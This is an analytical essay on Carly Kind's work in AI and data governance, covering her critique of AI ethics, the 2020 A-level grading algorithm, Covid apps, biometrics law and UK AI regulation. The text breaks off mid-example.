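# Carly Kind on AI governance: the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Australian Privacy Commissioner's office

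## From human rights law to a critique of AI ethics, 2019–2020

Carly Kind is an Australian human rights lawyer who works on the rules for data and artificial intelligence. From July 2019 until early 2024 she was the first director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London. Since February 2024 she has been Privacy Commissioner at the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the regulator that enforces Australia's Privacy Act 1988. Both jobs are in public-interest AI governance, meaning rules and institutions for AI that are judged by their effects on the public and shaped partly by the people affected.

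Most of Kind's work concerns the harm AI systems already do through discrimination, surveillance or misuse of personal data. In 2020 she was writing about exam grades, visa applications and face recognition. Existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of human prospects, became a major topic of debate in her field only in 2023. Foundation models (large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses) and "frontier AI" (the UK government's term for the most capable general-purpose models) also became major topics only then.

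She grew up as Carly Nyst on Queensland's Gold Coast, the daughter of a criminal defence lawyer. Her first job was at the small Brisbane firm of activist lawyer Andrew Boe, where she worked on the inquest into an Aboriginal man's death in custody on Palm Island (Cropp, *Straight-shooting Australian enforcer wants to put privacy on the map*, 2024). She then moved to Switzerland to work in the United Nations human rights system, partly because Australia had no human rights act.

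Kind's interest in privacy began with concern about state power. In an interview that the OAIC (2024) republished, she recalled that her early career coincided with the 11 September attacks and the war on terror, and that she grew worried about "national security intrusions into the personal realm". Her family also influenced her. Her grandfather had fought in the French resistance, and her father passed on his horror of unaccountable state power. She came to see privacy as a right that other rights, including free expression, depend on.

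She became legal director of Privacy International, a London campaign group, and ran its strategic litigation, which means lawsuits that aim to change the law as well as to win the case. She was involved in the first case against the UK intelligence services for breaching the country's surveillance laws, which Cropp credits with leading to an overhaul of the whole surveillance framework. She then worked as a consultant for almost five years. She wrote data protection frameworks for UN agencies in West Africa and ethics guidelines for telecoms companies, and spent nearly two years promoting data protection law in Asia and Latin America for the European Commission.

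The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds social research, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 to make data and AI "work for people and society". It provided £5 million over five years and brought in eight partners, including the Royal Society, the Royal Statistical Society and the technology trade body techUK. In the foundation's announcement, *Carly Kind appointed Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute*, Kind called the ethical and fair governance of these technologies "the most pressing challenge to individual rights and societal values we face". She also saw "cause for great optimism" in what the technologies might do about disease, inequality and climate change.

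Kind's job was to build the staff, develop the research and policy priorities, and set up working groups and partnerships. The board was to set strategy and remit, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Sir Alan Wilson appointed Executive Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute*. Board members would also choose questions to investigate, according to the foundation's *First board members appointed to lead Ada Lovelace Institute*. An Institute report is therefore weak evidence of Kind's own views unless she signed it.

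### The "third wave" essay

Kind published an essay under her own name in VentureBeat (2020), a technology news site, in August 2020. The Institute had recently hosted a session at CogX, a large AI conference, with the half-joking title "The Ethics Panel to End All Ethics Panels". Kind had grown impatient with conceptual debate, and she argued that AI ethics was entering a third wave, which "supersedes the two waves that came before it".

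Philosophers dominated the first wave, which produced lists of principles. Kind counted 74 sets of ethical principles or guidelines for AI between 2016 and 2019. She attributed the rush to panic after a machine beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and after the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election made people afraid of what algorithms were doing on Google and Facebook. She complained that the lists repeated the same few concepts and were seldom specific enough to settle anything about a particular use. They also put ethics ahead of law and rested on the assumption that AI would help with whatever problem was at hand. Critics suspected "ethics washing", the use of ethics talk to hold off regulation, and Kind thought big technology companies' funding of this work made the suspicion more credible.

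Computer scientists led the second wave. They tried to build fairness into the software by measuring a model's errors or constraining its outputs. Kind supported their concern with two pieces of evidence. The Gender Shades study had found that face recognition software from Microsoft and IBM made more mistakes on women and people of colour. A 2016 ProPublica investigation had examined COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It found that Black defendants were far more likely than White defendants to be wrongly scored as high-risk, while White defendants were more likely to be wrongly scored as low-risk. The direction of the errors mattered because a wrong high-risk score can deprive a defendant of their liberty, while a wrong low-risk score benefits them.

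Kind accepted both findings but disputed the remedy. If face recognition fails on some groups, a company can fix it by collecting more images of their faces, and the result is a better surveillance tool. She quoted the legal scholar Julia Powles, who had warned that people fighting bias this way "simply render humans more machine readable". Companies had also adopted the fairness framing rather quickly. Facebook announced a bias-checking tool in May 2018, and IBM followed in September.

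Kind thought the missing idea was that AI systems are sociotechnical, meaning that their effects depend on the people and institutions around them as well as on the code. Fairness metrics help determine whether a system works, but not whether anyone should be using it. This distinction matters most in biometrics, technology that identifies or classifies people by bodily traits such as the face, because a more accurate biometric system may also be more intrusive.

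Her third wave was about power and justice, and she described it mostly through events. School students had marched against an algorithm that same month. A Dutch court had shut down a fraud detection algorithm, and the Court of Appeal in London had found police use of facial recognition unlawful. A UK government department had stopped sorting visa applications with AI, and Amazon and IBM had suspended sales of facial recognition. She also wanted practical tools, and the Institute was working on two kinds. An algorithmic audit is an inspection of a system, in use or ready for use, to find out how it behaves and whether it meets a standard. An algorithmic impact assessment is done earlier, to work out whom a system may affect and how.

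### The 2020 A-level algorithm

A-levels are the exams that decide most university places in England. The government cancelled them in March 2020 because of the pandemic and told the exam regulator, Ofqual, to produce grades that followed a similar pattern to earlier years. Ofqual asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. According to Ofqual's executive summary, the estimates would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7 per cent to 13.9 per cent in a single year. So for most classes Ofqual kept the rankings and set the estimates aside.

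The report itself, Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), works through one school. Over three years 89 of its students had taken a subject and six had got an A*, which is 6.7 per cent. Ofqual then compared the 2020 class with its predecessors, using their results in GCSEs, the exams that students take at 16. On national patterns, 6.5 per cent of the new class should get an A*, against 5.2 per cent of the earlier ones. The formula for the share of students at a given grade or above was

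P = c + r(q − p)

where c is the school's past share, q and p are the predictions for the new and old students, and r is the proportion of students with usable GCSE records (the lower of the old and new figures, here 0.89). That makes 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or about 7.9 per cent. The class had 35 students, so the top three in the teachers' ranking got an A*. By the same arithmetic the student in 35th place got a U, a fail, whatever grade the teacher had estimated. A later step could still move borderline students to bring the national totals into line.

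Ofqual made an exception for small classes. Where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting past years, there was too little data to rely on, so Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' generous estimates. The exception covered 97 per cent of schools that entered students for Latin and 29 per cent of those that entered students for psychology.

Results came out on 13 August. Ofqual had lowered 39 per cent of grades from the teachers' estimates and raised about 2 per cent. About 25,000 grades fell by two steps or more. In the Institute's analysis, *Can algorithms ever make the grade?*, Jones and Safak (2020) reported that the model disproportionately marked down high-performing students at historically low-performing schools. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points on 2019 at private schools, which have small classes, and by 0.3 points at sixth-form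 and further education colleges.

Whether poorer students lost out depends on the comparison. MPs on the education committee cited government figures showing that, for grades C and above, the gap between teachers' estimates and final grades was 10.42 per cent for students from lower socioeconomic groups and 8.34 per cent for those from higher ones. Ofqual instead compared the results with earlier years and found that the share of the poorest third getting an A or above had risen slightly, from 20 to 21 per cent. Both calculations can be right, because poorer students' grades fell further below their teachers' estimates but were no worse than poorer students usually get.

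The scheme failed over appeals. Just before results day, the education secretary announced that students could appeal on the basis of their mock exam results. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told the House of Commons Education Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2020) that Ofqual published rules for this on the Saturday afternoon, the minister rang that evening to object, and the board met at about ten that night. By Sunday evening Ofqual had abandoned the algorithm. On 17 August Taylor apologised and gave every student the higher of the two grades (*Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, 2020).

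He told the MPs that the "fundamental mistake was to believe that this would ever be acceptable". If 1,000 students each have an 80 per cent chance of an A, in a normal year 200 of them miss it in the exam. Ofqual had in effect chosen those 200 in advance, and each of them could reasonably think of themselves as an A student.

Kind did not apply her three waves to this case in detail, but it tests them well. Principles would probably not have stopped the algorithm, since Ofqual already professed fairness and had legal duties to issue valid grades, maintain standards and command public confidence. A standard bias check would probably not have stopped it either, since Ofqual compared results by sex, ethnicity, first language, special needs, free school meals and neighbourhood income, and found no evidence of bias. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public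 confidence* (2021) agreed that attainment gaps had not widened, but found that the grading models in all four UK nations had failed to win public confidence.

The justice approach does better because it starts with who set the goal. Ministers wanted to hold grades down, and individual students suffered for it. Outsiders had little chance to object in time. When the Royal Statistical Society offered independent experts, Ofqual asked for a five-year non-disclosure agreement, and it published the exact model only on results day. Taylor himself came close to this view in *Is the algorithm working for us?*, a 2021 paper for the Centre for Progressive Policy, a think tank. He argued that the algorithm was not biased and did what Ofqual had asked of it, but that the request was unfair.

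Ofqual's grades also raised a legal question of the sort Kind thought the principles had crowded out. European data protection law restricts automated decision-making, in which software makes decisions about people wholly or largely by itself. Ofqual maintained that this rule did not apply to its grades because of human review, and the UK's data protection regulator accepted this. Norway's regulator proposed to order the correction of International Baccalaureate grades that a similar model had produced.

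Kind's comment at the time was milder than her essay. In Civil Service World's *Five data-ethics and AI experts on... what we can learn* she wrote that the algorithm had done "immeasurable harm to trust and confidence" in public bodies' use of such systems. She offered four conditions for doing better, taken from an Institute report on the NHS contact-tracing app: published evidence that the system works, independent review, clear limits on data use, and attention to vulnerable groups. None of these conditions addresses whether the system should exist. Another contributor, Cori Crider of the legal campaign group Foxglove, raised that question, calling the fiasco "political, not technical". Jones and Safak even thought a standardisation algorithm could in principle have been an effective answer to a hard problem.

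### Did the waves succeed one another?

Kind's own dates show that her three waves of AI ethics did not really follow one another. ProPublica published on COMPAS in 2016, the year her first wave starts, and she wrote that the second emerged "at the same time". Her examples of the second, technical wave include Microsoft's 2018 ethical principles, which put "fairness" first but are still a list of principles. Privacy International, with Kind as its legal director, was taking governments to court before the first wave began. Her third wave is at least as much a continuation of that older tradition of rights litigation, in a field that had neglected it, as a new phase of AI ethics.

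"Supersedes" is an even weaker claim. Kind credited the moratoria at Amazon and IBM to years of campaigning by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who wrote Gender Shades, and their measurements gave the campaign its evidence. In the exams case, too, Ofqual's own tables show the advantage to private schools. Kind's objection holds against people who stop at the metric, but the audits she wanted also need one.

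Courts, ministers and angry teenagers brought about most of the victories she listed, and she gave little evidence that a change of mood among AI ethicists contributed much. She conceded that the technology sector had by no means accepted the new approach.

Defenders of principles could fairly reply that Kind's four conditions for trustworthy technology are themselves principles, and so, presumably, are the contents of the New Zealand Algorithm Charter, which she listed among the third wave's achievements. Protesters and judges also need some standard to appeal to. On this view, the 74 documents lacked enforcement and should be put into law. Kind would probably have agreed that legislation was needed. But Ofqual already had a statutory duty to command public confidence, and this did not prevent the failure, so legal force alone is not enough.

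Teachers' estimates, which replaced the algorithm, put 37.7 per cent of grades at A or above, against 25.2 per cent in 2019. Taylor told the House of Commons Education Committee that standardisation had reduced the advantage of private schools. If so, scrapping it restored some of that advantage. Jones and Safak noted a concern from Ofqual's consultation that teachers under-predict the grades of Black students. Asking whether a system should be used also requires asking what would replace it, which Kind's essay does not do.

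Kind was harder on her own organisation. Near the end of the essay, she disclosed that the Institute's panel at CogX, the one meant to end all ethics panels, had included no people of colour. She wrote that critics had been right to object and that the organisers were "hugely regretful". She added that Europeans and North Americans could not define ethical AI by themselves.

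## Covid technology, facial recognition and proposals for law, 2020–2022

On 13 October 2020, two months after the essay appeared, Kind gave evidence to the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee alongside Jeni Tennison of the Open Data Institute and Jiahong Chen, a legal researcher at Nottingham. Her answers are in the committee's *Online harms and the ethics of data* (2020).

She told the MPs it was "quite clear" that self-regulation had failed, particularly for the big platforms. She did not think the companies were bad actors, but said they were too big, and made too much money from using personal data to sell advertising, to have much reason to slow down. She argued that regulators had to be able to inspect the companies' systems. They would need technical staff, powers to demand information and access to algorithms, and specific standards to test the algorithms against,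 because "broad notions of ethics will not be sufficient". She compared the work to financial auditing, where inspectors interview people as well as reading the books, and she wanted it for public bodies as well as companies.

She was less scathing about data ethics than she had been in the essay. By her count there were now about 100 sets of principles, which shared six or seven ideas, such as fairness, privacy and human control. The hard part was deciding what those ideas require in a given case.

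Her answers are somewhat in tension. She wanted specific thresholds, but she also said that nobody knew how to regulate online technology. She preferred processes (impact assessments, audits, redress) to "hard and fast rules" that the next software update would make obsolete. A company can complete an impact assessment and carry on as before unless a threshold requires it to stop. The Institute's later proposals mostly started from process and added thresholds where the stakes were highest.

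Kind's main worry about the public sector was secrecy. She said at least 60 local authorities were using software to score families' risk of homelessness or children's need for care, and the public had no list of them. She thought people should be able to know when an algorithm was being used to judge them, get a human explanation and seek a remedy. When an MP asked which hidden algorithm would surprise people most, she could not name one, because there was too much "opacity" about where algorithms were being used.

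The Conservative MP Damian Hinds pressed Kind on whether people really care about their data, given how they behave online. She answered that people's use of Facebook is weak evidence of how much they care, since those who want to join in community life often have no alternative. But Hinds was also asking about privacy settings and cookie notices, where people do have a choice, and Kind admitted that she had no quantitative evidence on those. Much of what she knew came from citizens' juries, small groups who hear evidence and debate a question. The Institute later relied heavily on such juries in its case for new law.

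### Contact-tracing apps and vaccine passports

By the time of that hearing, the Institute had been working on pandemic technology for six months. A contact-tracing app uses Bluetooth to record which other phones have been nearby, so that it can warn people if someone they met tests positive. NHSX, the NHS's digital unit, was building one in spring 2020.

On 20 April the Institute published a rapid evidence review, *Exit through the App Store?*, and set out its conclusions in *Should the UK Government use technology to transition...?* (2020). It found no evidence to support immediately launching a contact-tracing app or immunity certificates. It said that before any launch, a new group of independent advisers should check that the app worked, that enough people were likely to use it and that there was enough testing capacity to support it. It also said that installation should be voluntary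 and that Parliament should pass an act limiting what the data could be used for, who could see it and how long anyone could keep it.

Kind said that the government was "right to explore" such measures but that a premature launch could destroy trust in tools that might help later. She thought the public would accept extra surveillance in an emergency if it was clearly justified, and she asked for "cast-iron 'sunset' clauses" to dismantle it afterwards. A journal summary of the review under her name, *Exit through the App Store?* (2020), covered the same proposals. Two weeks later, her colleague Imogen Parker objected in *Provisos for a contact tracing app* (2020) that NHSX's design relied on users reporting their own symptoms, let them upload data to a central database and might gain new functions after launch.

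The government refused to legislate. Harriet Harman, chair of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, had sent a draft bill to the health secretary, Matt Hancock. Hancock (2020) replied on 21 May that the Data Protection Act and the Human Rights Act already provided "the necessary powers, duties and protections".

The app then failed for a different reason. In *NHS COVID 19 App*, an internal memo of 15 June, Gould and Bailie (2020) told ministers that it was detecting only a small proportion of contacts on Apple phones, while a version built on Google and Apple's system detected almost all of them. Three days later the government announced the switch to that system in *Next phase of NHS coronavirus (COVID-19) app announced* (2020), although the system could not yet estimate distance well enough. In the new design, phones did the matching themselves and no central database held people's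 contacts.

The replacement came out in September, and it seems to have worked. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* estimated that the app's contact tracing prevented about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year. The plausible range is wide (450,000 to 1.4 million cases), largely because nobody knows exactly how much people cut their contacts after a warning.

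On these figures, it was wrong to dismiss contact-tracing apps altogether. The Institute had objected to a launch in spring 2020, and Gould and Bailie's memo supports that objection. The Institute's demand for an act of Parliament looks weaker, since the app achieved these results without one. In the Institute's defence, the new design provided some of the protection the act would have given, because it kept no central list of contacts for officials to misuse. The government closed the app in 2023, and Parliament had never passed a dedicated law for it.

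Researchers at the Institute were still cautious in 2022. In the Information Law and Policy Centre's *How to improve contact tracing apps for future public health crises*, they pointed out that there was no established way to evaluate such apps and that download counts are a limited measure.

Kind came to like one part of the new app, the QR codes that let people check in without handing over their details. At the October hearing, an MP described women who had given their phone numbers to pubs for contact tracing and then received unwanted messages from people with access to the lists. Kind said the QR codes would have avoided much of this if they had been there from the start. She drew the broader lesson that there is "no such thing as beta testing on the public".

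Vaccine passports raised a harder question, because they decide who may go where. The Institute convened an expert group under the bioethicist Jonathan Montgomery, which reported in *What place should COVID-19 vaccine passports have in society?* (2021). Its first finding, according to SCL's *Roll-out of digital vaccine passport not currently justified says Ada Lovelace Institute* (2021), was that a person's vaccination status was not clear evidence of their risk to others. In May 2021 the Institute turned this work into six tests, listed in *Six requirements the UK, and other national governments, must meet before permitting vaccine passports* (2021):

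- scientific confidence that the scheme would improve public health
- a specific and limited purpose
- clear law on permitted uses, with redress
- a design that takes account of how venues and people would actually use it
- public legitimacy
- protection against later misuse

Kind called these "high thresholds", but she was more open to passports than the list suggests. She said it was "possible that the case can be made" for using them domestically and for travel, though she worried that they might distract from vaccinating the world. A minister might still object that six unweighted tests are not enough to decide whether to open a nightclub in a winter wave, and that delay also causes deaths. The Institute did accept that some uses, such as for care home workers, might be easier to justify than others.

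According to the Institute for Government's *Covid passports*, the UK government announced a compulsory pass for high-risk venues in England, dropped the plan in September 2021 and revived it in December. From 15 December, nightclubs and large events had to check that visitors were vaccinated or had recently tested negative. The requirement ended on 27 January 2022, and the other UK nations dropped theirs the following month.

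There was little evidence of benefit. A leaked Cabinet Office analysis suggested that the pass might cut transmission by 1 to 5 per cent. One study found that passes increased vaccination, but only in countries where uptake had been low. The English scheme seems not to have met the first of the six tests.

### Audits, impact assessments and NHS data

Kind's essay had asked for practical tools, and the Institute had by then tried to define them. People were using "audit" and "impact assessment" almost interchangeably. The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) sorted the terms into four methods:

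| Method | When | Who does it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | After launch | Researchers, journalists | Testing outputs for one suspected kind of bias |
| Regulatory inspection | After launch | Regulators, professional auditors | Checking the whole system against law or norms |
| Risk assessment | Before launch | Whoever builds or commissions the system | Predicting effects on people and society |
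| Impact evaluation | After launch | Researchers, policymakers | Measuring the effects that occurred |

Researchers can audit a system for bias without access to its code. They can write a program that sends a site thousands of requests, set up fake accounts, or recruit real users to share what they see. Gender Shades was an audit of this kind, and the companies responded by releasing new versions of their systems. When researchers repeated the test a year later, error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. But a system that passes a test for gender bias may still discriminate by race or cause harm unrelated to bias.

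An inspection covers much more, including the staff and procedures around the software, and it usually requires the company's cooperation or the legal power to compel that cooperation. Kind therefore spent much of her evidence on regulators' powers. The two organisations admitted that many of these methods were not "ready to roll out".

The Institute's best worked example of an assessment before launch came in February 2022, for researchers and companies that wanted scans from a planned NHS database, the National Medical Imaging Platform. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) takes them through seven steps:

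1. The team spends three to five hours working through best-case and worst-case scenarios, including what happens if the system fails, and ranks the possible harms.
2. It submits the answers with its application, and a data access committee screens them.
3. Patients and members of the public discuss the project at a workshop, and an independent note-taker reports to the committee.
4. The team revises its assessment.
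5. The committee decides whether to release the data.
6. The NHS publishes the assessments of successful applicants.
7. The team revisits its assessment after two years, or sooner if the project changes course.

The fifth step gives teams a reason to do the exercise well, because those that do it badly may not get the scans. This is a far better incentive than a voluntary checklist offers, but it also limits where the model can be used, since most developers do not need anything from a public gatekeeper. The sixth step is weaker than it could be because outsiders may never see the rejected projects, which might teach them the most.

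Applicants already had to complete a data protection impact assessment and follow medical device rules, so they could reasonably ask why they had to fill in another form. The Institute replied that the existing checks paid little attention to wider social effects and gave patients too small a role.

The government announced an NHS pilot in *UK to pilot world-leading approach to improve ethical adoption of AI in healthcare* (2022). Octavia Reeve, the interim lead, spoke for the Institute in the announcement, so it is not evidence of any personal role by Kind. The NHS scheme required use of the assessment, but UK law in 2026 does not require one for AI in general.

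The imaging project was one part of the Institute's work on NHS data. From 2020 to 2023 the Institute also worked with the Health Foundation, a charity, to study who loses out when health services go digital. That programme ended with the Institute's *Access denied?* (2023), which came out while Kind was on leave.

### The Citizens' Biometrics Council and the case for a new law

The Institute's longest campaign of the period was on facial recognition. It began with a YouGov survey of 4,109 adults in July 2019. Seventy per cent thought police should be able to use the technology in public if it helped to reduce crime, and 65 per cent opposed banning it from policing. But 55 per cent wanted the government to limit police use to specific circumstances, and 77 per cent were uncomfortable with shops using it to track customers.

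In 2020 the Institute set up the Citizens' Biometrics Council to find out what people thought about biometrics once they knew more about the subject. According to Chang (2022), in *Countermeasures*, the Institute recruited 50 people with a range of social backgrounds, political attitudes and views about technology. It also ran three focus groups, for people from ethnic minorities, LGBTQ+ people and disabled people, and some of the participants also sat on the council. Over eight months the members spent more than 60 hours in workshops, where they questioned police technologists, campaigners, regulators and people from industry. The members set their own question: "What is or isn't ok when it comes to the use of biometrics?"

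They wanted more comprehensive law, an independent body with real authority to oversee it, and minimum standards for design and use, but did not call for sweeping bans. They also wanted people to be able to refuse in everyday settings such as shops, though they accepted that consent might not be possible in an emergency.

The council's fifty members cannot represent a whole country, and an organisation that chooses the speakers can influence the conclusions. The Institute had an independent board oversee the process, and it could use the survey to check how widely views were held. But it had good reason not to rely on the survey alone. Only 6 per cent of the respondents, about 250 people, were Black, Asian or from another ethnic minority. They were more uncomfortable than average with police use, and they belong to the groups that the technology is more likely to misidentify. A majority vote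 would override their concerns. I think the council is better evidence of what people ask for once they have heard the arguments, while the survey is better evidence of how many people already hold those views.

The legal case came from a review by the barrister Matthew Ryder, which the Institute commissioned in 2020 after a Commons committee had called for one. Ryder's team interviewed 24 people, including police officers, regulators and ministers. It found a patchwork of laws with several gaps:

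- Data protection law gives biometric data its strongest safeguards only when someone uses the data to identify a person. A system that guesses a person's mood, sex or ethnicity from their face may escape them.
- Human rights law does not adequately cover private companies.
- People can generally complain only after a breach has happened.

In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had the power to use live facial recognition but had used it unlawfully, because the legal framework did not sufficiently protect people's rights. Lawyers and police disagreed about what this landmark ruling meant in practice.

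*Countermeasures*, written by Madeleine Chang for the Institute, used these findings to propose a new act covering public and private users, and both identifying people and sorting them into categories. A new regulator would require every biometric system to meet scientific standards of accuracy and validity. Before a system was used in public services, in public spaces or for significant decisions about individuals, the regulator would also decide whether it was proportionate, weighing harm to individuals, groups and society, so even a perfectly accurate system could fail. This assessment was the closest the Institute came to the "specific thresholds" that Kind had asked MPs for.

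Chang wanted a moratorium until the act passed. It would cover using biometrics to pick people out of a crowd in public places, and to sort people into categories in public places and services. The citizens had not proposed a moratorium, though some of them had commented on a draft of her recommendations in January 2022. Kind presented the work to the press. In her statement in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Urgent need for new laws governing biometric technologies* (2022), she called for "new primary legislation on biometrics" and did not mention the moratorium.

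When MPs asked Kind about a digital bill of rights in 2020, she told them the priority was to enforce existing rules. A critic could cite that answer against the biometrics proposal, and add that a new regulator would overlap with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The gaps in the law that Ryder identified are a good answer to the first objection, since better enforcement cannot help where the law does not reach. On the second, Kind had already warned that the ICO had become "the regulator for everything" and lacked the staff for it.

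The moratorium is more open to dispute, because it would have stopped police uses that most of the survey's respondents accepted. Gikay, a legal academic at Brunel University, urged the government to weigh a range of views and evidence, and listed Ryder's proposal among calls for a "blanket prohibition" (Gikay, 2026). If the Law Gazette's account is right, this overstates the proposal, which was for a moratorium until better laws were in place.

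In 2025 the UK still had no single law on biometrics, and the Institute questioned whether many existing uses were lawful, as Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK* reported. Gikay was responding to a Home Office consultation on a legal framework, open at the start of 2026. The consultation concerned law enforcement, so it would leave out many of the shops, schools and employers that Chang wanted an act to cover.

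### Proposals for general law

The Institute also worked on general laws for AI and data, though other authors wrote most of this work. Harry Farmer's *Regulate to innovate* (November 2021) proposed AI-specific statutory rules across sectors, a central government body to oversee them, and more money and shared expertise for regulators. Farmer argued that regulation would encourage innovation, because companies invest more readily when they know the rules and customers adopt what they trust. This was his reply to the obvious objections that new rules would slow British companies down and duplicate the work of existing regulators. His argument is plausible, though it depends on the rules being clear. In its 2023 white paper, the government chose principles without a new statute, and at the start of 2026 the UK still had no general AI act.

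The European Union was already drafting its AI Act. In March 2022 the Institute published an expert opinion by the law professor Lilian Edwards, who found four problems in the draft. It treated AI like a product with a single maker, although many companies may adapt a system before anyone uses it, so Edwards wanted duties shared along the chain. It gave the people affected almost no rights, and she wanted them to be able to complain. Its risk categories seemed arbitrary to her, and she asked for criteria to justify and update them. It also didn't require a full assessment of a system's effect on fundamental rights, which she wanted completed before the system was used.

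More duties mean more paperwork, which is hardest on small companies. Edwards essentially answered that product safety checks cannot catch a harm that depends on where and on whom someone uses the system. The final Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights and lets people complain to a regulator. Many others had campaigned for the same changes, so the Institute deserves only part of the credit. In 2026 the Act's duties were still taking effect in stages.

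In September 2021 the UK government consulted on removing Article 22 of the country's data protection law, the restriction on automated decisions that had come up over the A-level grades. The government argued that the article was unclear and held back useful automation. The Institute wanted the safeguards kept and strengthened. Ofqual had successfully argued that the article did not cover its grades, which suggests that the safeguards did need strengthening.

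The government dropped the proposal for outright removal in 2022. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead lets organisations make more decisions by software alone, but they must tell people and let them contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

*Rethinking data and rebalancing digital power* (November 2022) was the most ambitious of these projects. It came from a working group chaired by the economist Diane Coyle and Paul Nemitz, a European Commission official. The group wanted to make large platforms work with rival services, take control of data away from dominant companies, build new public-interest institutions to manage that data, and regularly involve the public in technology policy.

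Opening up platforms can conflict with privacy, because data that moves more freely is harder to protect. The group's solution was to put trustworthy institutions in charge of access. Competition law now goes part of the way towards opening up platforms, as a 2024 act lets the UK's competition regulator order the most powerful technology companies to make their services work with others. Public participation has made less progress. Ministers can consult a citizens' panel and then ignore it, as they largely did with the one on biometrics.

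## Foundation models, the UK white paper and the Bletchley Park summit, 2023–2024

Francine Bennett, a data specialist who had sat on the Institute's board since 2019, covered Kind's maternity leave from May to December 2023, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Francine Bennett to step in as Interim Director* (2023). Bennett was still interim director when the Nuffield Foundation published *Carly Kind will step down as Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute*, which gave February 2024 as Kind's leaving date. In October 2023, Michael Birtwistle, the associate director for law and policy, gave evidence for the Institute to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee for its *Large language models* (2023).

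The Institute published a great deal on foundation models during those months, but none of it is good evidence of what Kind herself thought, and few statements of her own are on record from the period.

### Kind on present harms and future risk

Kind made her fullest statement in early 2023, a few weeks after Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. She was on a panel with Julie Brill of Microsoft and Stephen Almond of the ICO, and the transcript is in Chatham House's *Who Gains from Artificial Intelligence*. Brill began with the benefits, such as first drafts of reports and help for doctors with puzzling symptoms. Kind replied that this sounded like an interesting tool in a research lab, but the public already had it. She objected to a "permanent beta mode", in which companies release unfinished products to see how people use them. She had made the same complaint about contact-tracing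 apps in 2020. She wanted to discuss how a technology moves from research to general use, and whether regulators and the public get a say in it.

Brill answered that Microsoft had first given the new Bing to a limited group of technologists and reporters. One of them, Kevin Roose of the New York Times, had drawn the chatbot into a disturbing two-hour conversation, and Microsoft then limited chats to about six queries. She compared this to the controlled launch of a new drug. This is a fair defence of staged release, although Microsoft, unlike a drug company, did not need a regulator's permission to launch.

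Kind called Microsoft "one of the best actors" in self-regulation but thought it was the wrong body to settle the larger questions. If doctors start relying on a chatbot's summary of the research, that may change what medical students need to learn and what counts as expertise. She argued that no company can decide that for a health system, and that some of these choices are political trade-offs. She also hoped that the days of ethical codes were over. Asked for one idea to close, she suggested governing AI like a newly discovered natural resource, by taxing it and sharing the benefits. She offered this as a provocation and did not develop it, but it fits her earlier remark that everybody's data had helped to build the technology.

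On 19 April 2023 Kind gave introductory remarks at a roundtable on the government's AI white paper, which Policy Connect held through the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Data Analytics, an informal group of MPs and peers. Participants complained that the white paper left some sectors without a regulator. The complaint can't be attributed to Kind because the meeting was under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

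Her later remarks mostly concern older and more ordinary technology. Burton (2023), in *Keystroke-tracking tech leaves privacy rules out of date*, reported a month after the Bletchley summit that, to illustrate outdated regulation, she cited software that assesses job applicants by their keystrokes and eye movements. In March 2024 an interviewer asked what would occupy her as commissioner. According to the text on the OAIC website, she replied that generative AI was "the standard answer", but that many of the most harmful privacy practices had been "commonplace for some time".

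She did want AI to slow down. Kind (2024), in *How to power up a privacy program for emerging and evolving technologies*, advised privacy staff that "you can't go wrong with a precautionary approach", and worried that AI was concentrating power in the few companies that already held the data and computing capacity. In remarks to the Sydney Morning Herald, summarised in IAPP's *Australia's privacy commissioner calls for AI safeguards*, she complained that the rush was "squeezing out the time we need to think", including about how existing laws apply. Her concern was that companies were deploying current models before anyone had worked out the rules, whereas the open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4 because of what the next models might do.

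Kind appears not to have commented publicly on the Bletchley summit or the risk of human extinction from AI. Her closest remark was to Cropp in September 2024, when she said that digital rights in general "may not be as existential an issue" as climate change but are just as systemic. She also told Cropp that the people vouching for what AI could do had "a vested interest" in it. These remarks don't establish that she is sceptical about extinction risk, and her silence is weak evidence of her view because she was on leave when the debate was at its loudest.

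### The white paper, and a worker with bad shifts

The government published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, in March 2023. It set out five principles: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision and get redress. Existing regulators would apply them in their own fields, so the Financial Conduct Authority would interpret "fairness" for banks and the medicines regulator would interpret "safety" for drugs. The government planned no new regulator and, at first, no new statute. Regulators would have no legal duty to consider the principles, though ministers said they might add one later. A central government team would watch for risks and help regulators coordinate.

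There is a decent case for this. Almond had made part of it at Chatham House, where he said that regulators deal with a technology's applications more than the technology itself, so most existing law should still work. A regulator that knows mortgages is also better placed than a new AI agency to spot a bad mortgage algorithm.

The Ada Lovelace Institute responded in July with *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023). It welcomed the central team, which it had asked for in *Regulate to innovate*, and made 18 recommendations under the headings of coverage, capability and urgency. Its main objection, on coverage, was that nobody would be in charge of applying the principles in recruitment, much of policing and the benefits system, because no specific regulator has clear overall responsibility for these areas.

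The Institute asked the law firm AWO to test this on three imagined cases. In one, an AI system that manages shifts at a workplace starts giving one worker worse hours than everyone else.

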